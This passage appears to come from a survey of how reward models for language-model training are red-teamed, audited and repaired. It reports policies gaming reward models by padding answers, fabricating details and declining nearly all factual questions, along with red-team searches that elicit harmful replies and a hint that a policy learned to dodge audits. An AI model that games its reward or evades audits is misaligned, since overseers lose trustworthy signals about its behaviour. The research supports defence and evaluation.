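How much a fault in the reward model matters depends partly on what the policy is likely to write. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the reward model and the policy together. A language model writes a request for harmful content, one harmful reply and one safe reply. It draws more often on topics and tactics that have worked before. The policy then answers the request, and another language model rates the harm in its answer from 0 to 5. The reward model scores the two prepared replies.

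| Type of failure | Does the policy write harmful content? | Does the reward model score harmful content highly? | What the developer repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | No | Yes | Reward model |
| Policy only | Yes | No | Policy |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Reward model, then policy |

When only the policy fails, further training can correct it, because the reward model gives its harmful answers low scores. When the reward model fails too, further training reinforces the harm, so the reward model has to be repaired first.

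Liang and colleagues applied this to a small Qwen policy and a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Before repair, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure, and afterwards 4.3% did. The second search used the same method, so the drop shows resistance to that method in particular. The rate also combines failures of the policy and the reward model, so it doesn't measure the reward model alone. Liang and colleagues describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous, with no clear line between a helpful answer and a harmful one. Some may be contested pairs, on which neither score is plainly wrong.

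Results on the original RewardBench are more informative about the reward model itself. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on the hardest group of requests that a model should decline, but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the repair made the reward model slightly too favourable to refusals.

To check the judge, three security specialists reviewed 100 answers. They agreed with every "safe" rating and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, which is good evidence that the verdicts on the policy's answers are correct. The verdicts on the reward model also depend on whether the prepared replies were as harmful or as safe as intended.

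### From single finds to stated biases

Pathmanathan and Huang note that REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them. A developer with 1,000 such examples still has to work out what they have in common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead search for descriptions of features, such as "triple spaces between words", in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026). They call a feature a bias if adding it raises the average reward while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it.

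A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The most promising features go back to a language model, which suggests variations, and the cycle repeats. The discovery of the triple-space bias began with a guess about typing errors, prompted by one in a sampled response. The reward model gave typing errors lower scores, but two rounds later a variation with extra spaces raised the score.

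The target was again the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on unseen prompts for both the reward model and the judge. In a follow-up test with questions about made-up events, adding false but plausible details raised the reward by 2.5 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means an annotator would choose the version with the false details 93% of the time. The judge chose it 16% of the time.

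In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to produce such descriptions directly. Given a prompt and two scored responses, the explainer lists behaviours that might account for the higher score. They test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the explainer to prefer listing behaviours that pass both tests.

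On one of the three reward models that He and colleagues studied, 48% of the best explainer's statements passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Because more than half of the best explainer's statements still failed at least one test, a stated bias remains a hypothesis until someone checks it.

From 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, RM-Mistral, the researchers derived six possible biases:

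- padding an answer without adding content;
- polished or technical wording;
- repeating the user's own details back to them;
- mentioning related uses that the user did not ask about;
- more forceful wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

Some of these behaviours could improve an answer. For example, a precise statement of uncertainty is helpful if it is accurate but misleading if the number is invented. RewardExplainer's two tests show only that a behaviour affects the score, so an independent judge still has to decide whether the effect is a fault.

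He and colleagues then added each bias to rejected responses and trained the reward models on the new pairs. They measured the result partly with RewardHackBench, a benchmark from *HARVE* (2026) that counts how often a reward model scores a good response above one written to exploit it. The new pairs raised RM-Mistral's score from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases. On another benchmark of judging biases, the new pairs raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%.

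### What a red-team report should state

The report should begin with the search budget, because a success rate is hard to interpret without it. If each attempt on a prompt has an independent 10% chance of success, 50 attempts will succeed at least once 99.5% of the time. A reader needs the number of attempts, the computing time, the stopping rule, and the success rates per attempt and per prompt. Liang and colleagues, for example, set their search to stop at 4,000 successes or 15,000 attempts.

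The report should also say what access the searchers had to the reward model. The method of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy only requires submitting text and receiving scores, so an outside auditor could use it. Other searches require the reward model's activations or weights.

A search's access and method matter even more when it finds nothing. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, with the exact answer as the gold reward. A search with full access to one model's internals failed, but a policy trained on that model's scores learned to write very short solutions that avoided errors by leaving out the substance. An audit report should include failed searches, with enough detail to show what they would have missed. It should also give the number of prompts, because finding nothing on 128 prompts is consistent with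 a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for that kind of search.

A red-teaming report should state who or what judged the responses found in the search, whether the judge took part in the search, and how often people agreed with the judge. It should also explain how the researchers handled ties and the order in which the judge saw the responses. Bukharin and colleagues counted a machine judge's preference only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order, which makes their success rate more conservative.

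The choice of prompts can hide a fault or exaggerate it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that formatting an answer as a list raised the Skywork model's score by 2.3 on requests for how-to guides, but by only 0.02 on average across a broad mixture of prompts. The broad average alone would have hidden this preference.

Red-team reports should give a separate success rate for each type of fault, with examples. In *HARVE*, eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one of them did so in only 21% of pairs where the exploit was to remove expressions of doubt.

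After a repair, the developer should repeat the original search and try a different one, since the repaired model may resist only the attack it was trained on. The report should give accuracy on ordinary pairs before and after the repair, and any side effects, such as a bias towards unnecessary refusals. It should also give the number of wrongly scored responses from the search that the developer kept out of the repair data, because only those can test whether the repair works on examples the model wasn't trained on.

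## The view that a reward model can be judged only with its policy

The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers exposed a serious fault in a reward model, but the fault does harm only if a policy writes such text. People who want to judge a reward model together with its policy argue more generally that the errors that matter are those on responses a particular policy produces, and that those responses change throughout training. A score for the reward model alone therefore leaves out the policy, which also helps determine the result.

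### Why equal accuracy can lead to opposite results

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses reward models that reverse the order of responses in only part of the quality range. Suppose one reward model reverses the better half, so that a merely average response gets the highest score of all. Another reverses the worse half and ranks the rest correctly. Each goes wrong only when both responses in a pair fall in its reversed half, so both have an accuracy of 75% on random pairs. Best-of-n sampling then gives very different results:

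| Responses drawn | Average quality of the chosen response, better half reversed | Average quality of the chosen response, worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile | 50th percentile |
| 4 | 66th percentile | 78th percentile |
| 100 | 51st percentile | 99th percentile |

Both reward models look useful with four draws, but with a hundred, one selects excellent responses and the other has lost nearly all its benefit. *Chasing the Tail* reports the same pattern. When the reward model's errors lie among the best responses, the policy's win rate can look acceptable near the starting policy and then collapse as the policy moves further away.

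Training the policy also changes which scoring rule would be best. A reward model that can't express human judgement exactly learns the closest approximation on the responses it was fitted to. A bonus for length may approximate human judgement well when answers run from 20 to 100 words, but badly once the policy writes 400-word answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and training.

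Updating the reward model during training helps only temporarily. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned to predict the scores of a stronger expert model, and the policy over-optimised it within 200 training steps. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised the new version within another 200 steps.

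### The over-optimisation curve

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early case from Atari games. Researchers took the reward model from their best run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

Gao and colleagues turned such observations into a curve in 2022. Their formula for best-of-n sampling has a counterpart for reinforcement learning:

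R = d(α − β log d)

With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas with best-of-n it falls to zero at twice the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held. They attribute most of the decline to responses moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained.

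Which of two reward models is better can depend on where along this curve a developer stops. Suppose that under best-of-n sampling the first has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the second has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. At d = 1, which corresponds to choosing the best of about six responses, the first gains 0.75 and the second 0.70. At d = 2, or the best of about 150, the first gains 1.0 and the second 1.2.

Other results from the same experiments fit this view less well. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same distance. The experiments also gave weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data were equally robust, however they had reached that loss. If both findings held generally, an auditor could learn a good deal about a reward model without its policy. But Gao and colleagues built every policy and reward model on GPT-3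 networks, so they did not test pairs built from different base models.

Divergence from the initial policy is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when compared by the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher score to match the gold reward of best-of-n sampling, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. Penalising divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

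*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward, the paper found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

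Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues found one for the achievable gain, and used it to recommend that the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify adding about 2.3 to the divergence limit. The rule still held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, they tested it only by selecting and reweighting responses from the starting policy, and left policy training to future work.

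### How well accuracy predicts policy regret

Wen and colleagues fitted ten reward models to partly flipped labels and paired them into 90 combinations of a gold reward and an imperfect one. For each combination, they optimised one policy for the gold reward and another, with identical settings, for the imperfect reward, then compared how much gold reward each policy gained. If the first policy gained 2 points and the second gained 1.5, the imperfect reward model had reduced the improvement by a quarter.

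Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning with PPO, a common algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different regret. This would not happen if their only fault were normally distributed random noise, because an accuracy of 75% would then always mean that half of the apparent improvement was real. The measured results included clear exceptions to this relationship. As optimisation continued, the gold score hardly fell with one choice of gold reward but fell for nearly every reward model with another.

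A correlation of 0.61 is fairly useful, but flipping labels is an easy test. The ten reward models started from the same Llama network and shared a dataset, so they lacked many of the systematic differences found between reward models from separate developers.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy again on responses written by the starting policy. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n sampling, to 0.64. The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source, which counts against the view that only the policy's own responses matter. The most informative pairs compared a very good response with a middling one for PPO, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further up the quality range, where only errors among good responses still matter.

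Using more responses per prompt also raised the correlation for PPO, from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. Calibration error was barely correlated with regret (0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO), so developers should not offer good calibration as evidence that a policy will improve.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses a given policy is likely to write. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, policy-gradient methods such as PPO have almost no difference in score to learn from.

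They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is.

A small example shows how accuracy and speed can come apart. A policy writes three responses with equal probability, and two reward models score them:

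| Response | True reward | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B ranks the fair response above the good one. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, the true reward initially rises in proportion to a sum over the responses. Each term multiplies the response's true reward, minus the average true reward, by its score, minus the average score:

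Model A: (−0.5)(−0.01) + (0)(0) + (0.5)(0.01) = 0.01

Model B: (−0.5)(−0.633) + (0)(0.367) + (0.5)(0.267) = 0.45

Model B at first improves the policy 45 times as fast as model A, because it pushes the policy strongly away from the poor response. The true reward starts at 0.5 and climbs to about 0.64 under model B, but only to 0.51 under model A in the same time. However, model B gives its highest score to the fair response, so the policy gradually settles on that response and the true reward falls back towards 0.5. Under model A, the true reward would eventually approach 1. A developer should therefore prefer model A unless training will stop early.

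In this example, model A's scores are the true rewards divided by 50, so the developer could easily make the model ideal by multiplying its scores by 50. A real reward model may be harder to fix. Its scores can vary widely across responses in general but barely differ among the responses this policy writes, and scaling up those small differences also scales up any errors in them. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so differences in overall scale don't explain their experimental results.

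They also prove that, for simple policies of this kind, a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower to improve the policy, by any factor, than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Their second result is that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. This can happen if the reward models single out different good responses, and each policy sometimes writes a different one of the two but almost never the other. With best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is the best choice for any policy.

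In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on each of six reward models. One of the six was the gold reward itself with its scores squeezed together, which made it perfectly accurate but gave it a low variance. After one pass through the prompts, they correlated properties of the reward models with the gain in gold reward:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
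|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative signs are weak evidence, because there were only six reward models and one was built to prove the point. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship with accuracy varies with the choice of reward models. They also found that with long enough training on an imperfect reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

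A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate, so the gold reward did not rise as much. A reward model needs both accuracy and high variance, and an auditor can't measure the variance without samples from the policy.

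### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) takes the argument further by sorting errors by their effect on training. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect. A wrong score for a bad response usually doesn't matter either if it is still below the policy's average score, because training will still discourage the response.

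Some errors that lower a reward model's ordinary accuracy even help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When trained on the true reward, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there. When Shang and colleagues wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

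They therefore propose an adjusted accuracy that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It requires samples from the starting policy but no training. To test it, they trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Information about the starting policy evidently improves the prediction but leaves most of the outcome unexplained.

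### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results in use. To test best-of-n sampling, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87, which strongly supports testing reward models in advance when they will be used for best-of-n sampling.

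Policy training gave different results. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released language model, with 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but above that level, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

Some reward models near the top of the benchmark did markedly worse than these. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different network from the policy's. Even this mismatch was fairly small, since Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model. Weakening the penalty for drift did not remove the problem. Results also suffered when the prompts used to fit the reward model differed from those used to train the policy. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly.

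Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. This is the clearest practical case for the view, since the reward model's benchmark score did not predict the failure. The experiments don't show why a shared origin matters so much. They may also understate over-optimisation, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide a late decline.

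*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the development of a reasoning model, reports a milder mismatch. Scores on the original RewardBench tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy raised its reward by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response lengths stayed much more stable and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

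### Correct verdicts for bad reasons

Written assessments offer another way to distinguish generative reward models of equal accuracy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model, using the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

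The written assessments suggest why. In an example from the paper, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is kind and gives its advice as a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. One judge can choose the first response for its empathy, and another can choose it for its bullet points. Both verdicts count as correct, but a policy trained on the second judge's verdicts can earn reward by adding bullet points.

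To measure how often correct verdicts had unsound reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, as did 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Further training aimed only at correct verdicts raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

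Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of verdicts that were correct and had sound reasons correlated with that performance at 0.92 to 0.96.

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for correct verdicts with sound reasons. The stricter measure still correlates more strongly on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin. Some of the six had also learned from explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro, so the stricter measure partly reflects how closely they imitate Gemini. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that one verdict can have several good reasons.

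These results support only part of the view. They show that accuracy can miss a disastrous difference between reward models that training a policy reveals. But the measure that did predict policy quality is computed from fixed data, without a policy. It requires a reward model that outputs explanations for its judgments, so it can't be applied to a conventional scorer, which outputs only a number.

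### The reply: policy tests are costly, late and hard to interpret

Casper and colleagues call judging a reward model through a policy expensive and noisy, and the research above supports the first claim. Shang and colleagues needed 156 training runs for their main comparison, which covered 13 reward models and four policies, with three repeats of each combination. A developer choosing between two or three candidates needs far fewer runs, and can use a smaller policy or a shorter run. But a small policy from another family may introduce the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found, and a short run may end before the gold reward starts to fall. Best-of-n sampling takes even less compute, but in Malik and colleagues' experiments it gave no sign of that mismatch.

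Theory may eventually make some of these runs unnecessary. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to estimate, from the starting policy's responses alone, how much reward an ideally trained policy could gain at each divergence. But its analysis of imperfect reward models assumes that their errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover a systematic fault such as a bonus for length.

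A developer can partly meet the objection that policy tests come too late by training a trial policy well before release and examining it at intervals, as Lai and colleagues did. The auditor must still wait until someone has built the reward model, chosen the training method and paid for a run, and by then the developer may be reluctant to start again.

A policy can also fail because of its training algorithm, and Wen and colleagues, like Gleave and colleagues, object that a policy test can't separate this from an error in the reward. Controlled comparisons reduce the problem. If two runs differ only in the reward model, and repeats give the same result, the reward model must account for the difference, at least in combination with that policy and algorithm. This combined effect is what matters to someone choosing a reward model for a particular run, but it is much less useful to someone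 repairing a failure, who can't tell from a bad policy which scores were wrong.

Two objections remain largely unanswered. Casper and colleagues point out that developers use human approval both to fit the reward model and to judge the finished policy. If people favour confident answers in both cases, a policy that has learned to sound confident will pass, and longer training won't expose the fault. The second objection is that if a reward model's quality depends on the policy, as this view holds, a good result applies only to the policy, prompts and amount of training tested. A developer who reuses the reward model for the next language model therefore has to test it again.

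## Does an audit before training predict what the policy will exploit?

A training run shows how one policy exploits a reward model, but developers would rather know this before they pay for the run. Experiments from 2026 suggest that an audit can sometimes predict the kind of failure if the auditor tests for the right fault. It is much harder to predict how much damage the failure will do, and repairing the faults that one policy exploited may not stop the next policy from exploiting others.

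### A forecast tested against an exact gold reward

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose gold reward a program can calculate exactly. A policy has to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's request, such as emailing a file to a public address. Each request has ten attributes, including the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. The program can therefore find every set of attributes that guarantees a decision regardless of the others and includes only attributes needed for that guarantee.

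The gold reward combines precision, the share of cited attributes that belong to such a reason, with recall, the share of that reason's attributes that the explanation cites. One explanation cited eight attributes when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its gold reward was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1), or about 0.55.

The researchers then made seven kinds of degraded checker to stand in for a flawed reward model. One, the sufficiency checker, tests only whether the cited attributes guarantee the decision. An explanation that cites every attribute always passes, so the one with eight attributes scored a perfect 1.00.

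To audit the checkers without a policy, the researchers wrote explanations of 60 requests with known citations. The explanations were faithful, incomplete, padded with every attribute, or wrong. The researchers measured each checker's error rate, which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also checked whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The sufficiency checker had an error rate of 20.8% and its scores were too high on average, which suggested that a policy would learn to pad its explanations.

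A policy with 4 billion parameters did this. After 150 training steps, it scored 0.940 with the sufficiency checker, but its gold reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The table shows the results for all seven kinds of checker, with two figures where the researchers trained twice. The audit figures in the table come from a second version of the audit, which used the same kind of cases as training.

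| Checker | Average score | Preferred the worse explanation | Final gold reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gold reward, for comparison | Correct | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Tests whether the citations guarantee the decision | Too high | 20.9% | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Tests only for missing attributes | Too high | 19.3% | 0.692 | Padding |
| Tests only the stated decision | Too high | 45.3% | 0.714 | Almost no learning |
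| Misreads each attribute 15% of the time | Too low | 19.2% | 0.678, 0.648 | Lower quality, no padding |
| Uses outdated rules | Too low | 6.6% | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Merges similar attributes | Slightly too high | 3.6% | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Asks a language model what the explanation cites | Too low | 9.0% | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

The error rate alone doesn't identify the failure. The sufficiency checker and the one that misreads attributes made about the same share of wrong choices, but only the first led the policy to pad its responses. The checker that tests only the decision made the most wrong choices, but it mostly stopped the policy from learning because nearly every response stated the right decision and got the same score. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore combine the audit with a short pilot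 run that shows how often scores tie. Their forecast takes little compute, but it still depends partly on the policy.

The audit's result also depended on testing for padding. An auditor who hadn't tested padded explanations would probably have rated the sufficiency checker much more highly. Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness with their Mirage reward, which looked perfect on data that included nothing near its false goal.

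The second version of the audit ran after the first set of training runs, so it explains those results more than it predicts them. A repeat on different software, with policies from two developers and predictions registered beforehand, provides better evidence. The sufficiency checker reduced the gold reward in all ten of these runs, and in seven the drop was more than twice its standard error. The checkers with outdated rules and merged attributes again did little or no harm. The researchers also predicted that the checker for missing attributes would cause padding and reduce the gold reward by more than 0.05. Both happened, and the gold reward fell by 0.122.

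### Why the size of the damage is harder to forecast

From the first set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues derived a formula for the gold reward lost compared with training on the exact reward:

loss ≈ β × share of wrong choices × share of steps that produce an update

The constant β is 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first run with the sufficiency checker, the formula predicts a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. On the new software, the formula predicted a loss of 0.31, but the actual loss was 0.08. Across the ten repeat runs, the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original two runs.

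The researchers could not explain the difference. Changing the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training did not close the gap. But when they gave a weak policy more practice on example explanations before reinforcement learning, the loss rose from 0.02 to 0.09. The checker was the same in both cases, so no audit of the checker alone could have predicted that increase.

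A test of the finished policy could also have been misleading. When the researchers tested six models on real security rules that none had trained on, the policy that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779. It cited nearly every relevant attribute, which made up for its many irrelevant citations. The differences in overall score were within the margin of error, but a developer looking only at that score would have had no reason to suspect the reward.

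### Forecasting what a preference reward model will teach

Most of those checkers were short programs with a known fault. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied reward models fitted to preference pairs, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. They built one reward model on a Qwen network and one on a Llama network, using preferences from the same pool, and matched the two models' accuracy at 79.8%. Two larger reward models supplied the labels, and their average score served as the gold reward. The researchers then trained a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy on each reward model.

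They also asked the policies about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented laws and novels. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored made-up details above honest uncertainty, by 0.46 standard deviations for one policy and 0.73 for the other. An auditor would have predicted more fabrication, and the rate did rise, from 83% to 97% for the Qwen policy and from 95% to 100% for the Llama policy.

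A forecast based on the audit would also have been right about sycophancy. Both reward models gave about the same score to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that didn't, and training on them left the policies about as sycophantic as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases the errors that a reward model rewards, whereas errors that it neither rewards nor penalizes persist without growing.

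Such a forecast would have failed for the Llama reward model. On the Llama policy's initial answers, this reward model also scored fabrication above honest uncertainty, by 0.56 standard deviations. Yet training reduced the policy's fabrication from 95% to 30%, because not answering earned more reward. The policy typically explained how to look the answer up instead. By the end of training, it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%. An auditor who compared only fabrication with honest uncertainty would have missed this third option.

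Best-of-n sampling also missed an exploit. When the researchers selected the best of up to 256 responses from the starting policies, formatting accounted for none of the excess reward, meaning the reward that the gold reward didn't support. After reinforcement learning, formatting accounted for 35% of the excess for the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model. Training can develop a habit over hundreds of steps, and best-of-n sampling can't find it if the starting policy doesn't already write that way. These policies and reward models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may not develop the same habits.

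### Repairing the faults that one policy found

Knowing about a fault in advance is most useful if the developer can remove it, and the obvious way to do that is to add examples of the fault to the preference data. Baldo and colleagues tried this on their counselling reward model. They had an unusually good list of faults to work from, 20 habits that appeared while a policy trained on that model, such as asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked.

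Each new pair contained two responses to the same prompt. They chose a preferred response that showed none of the habits and that the original reward model scored in its top quarter, and a rejected response that showed at least one habit. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and fitted a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original model. When they trained a policy on the new model, the reward score again kept rising while quality on the external benchmark rose and then fell.

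Baldo and colleagues describe the new policy's bad habits as mostly different from the old ones. By my count of their lists, that is only a modest majority, since about six of the 15 new entries closely resemble old ones, including stacked questions and repeating what the patient has just said. Some known faults therefore survived the repair, and other faults appeared. Two of the new habits were curt replies such as "Night." and generic sign-offs. Most of the old habits involved padding, so the added pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much. Fein and colleagues suspected a similar overcorrection in newer reward models that penalise long answers.

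This is one experiment, and its design may have limited the repair. The original reward model helped to choose the preferred responses, so any fault missing from the list could have carried over into the new data. By contrast, retraining on what Adv-RM found let policies train two to three times as long before reward hacking began, though it did not rule hacking out. The nearly unchanged accuracy also does not show whether a repair worked, because ordinary test pairs may contain few of the habits in question.

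### Adding penalties while the policy trains

Baldo and colleagues propose dealing with new habits as they appear. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses every five training steps. It sees the reward model's scores and looks for bad habits in the responses that training is about to reinforce. It can add one penalty to a list each time. A smaller language model checks every response against the list, and each match costs half a point:

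training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A padded reply that scores 1.5 but triggers two penalties drops to 0.5, so it now ranks below a plain reply that scores 0.9. A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled response triggers it.

The method improved results on both tasks. After 200 steps, the counselling policy scored 3.80 on the external benchmark and the story-writing policy 60.5, compared with 3.37 and 54.8 without penalties. Their best scores during training, 3.92 and 62.1, were also higher than without penalties. Both scores still fell slightly after peaking, so the penalties slowed reward hacking but may not have stopped it.

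The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, so the results could have favoured policies that met its own standards. When two other language models rated the same counselling conversations, the advantage was at least as large. The method also helped when the policy had to continue its own conversations for several turns, and when the policy was trained on the repaired reward model.

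Dynalize can't prevent a habit from starting. Replies that opened with "Okay" became more common, as they had without the method, until the list included a relevant penalty. The method also lets a language model override the preferences that the reward model learned from clinical psychologists. One penalty applies to repeatedly reassuring patients that they needn't do an exercise perfectly, which some psychologists might consider good practice. An auditor should therefore examine the penalties as well as the reward model, and ask relevant experts whether each penalty describes a real fault.

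### Checking a sample of responses during training

A developer can also send some of the policy's responses to a better judge throughout training. Wang and colleagues tested this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model, using the gold reward as the better judge. Each audited response received its gold reward, minus a penalty if the reward model's score exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance. The rest received the reward model's score.

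They varied the audit rate while keeping the expected fine the same. For a response that exceeded the tolerance by 0.5, the fine was 25 at an audit rate of 2% and 2.5 at 20%, so the expected fine was 0.5 in both cases. Two language models from another family then compared the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's.

| Share of responses audited | Fine per point above the tolerance | Win rate against the starting policy |
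|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | None | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 8%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% |
| All | None | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines. One likely reason is that a rare, large fine lets a few responses dominate an update. More frequent audits also put more of the gold reward into training. At the 5% audit rate, most of the improvement came from the fines, but the researchers did not run the same comparison at 20%.

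The targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to audit 5% of responses, but the two models' scores diverged further as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to about 8%. Per audit, targeting was no more effective than random selection. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which might mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

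Even a 5% rate is expensive if people do the judging. Each run produced 307,200 responses, so it would require about 15,000 human judgements.

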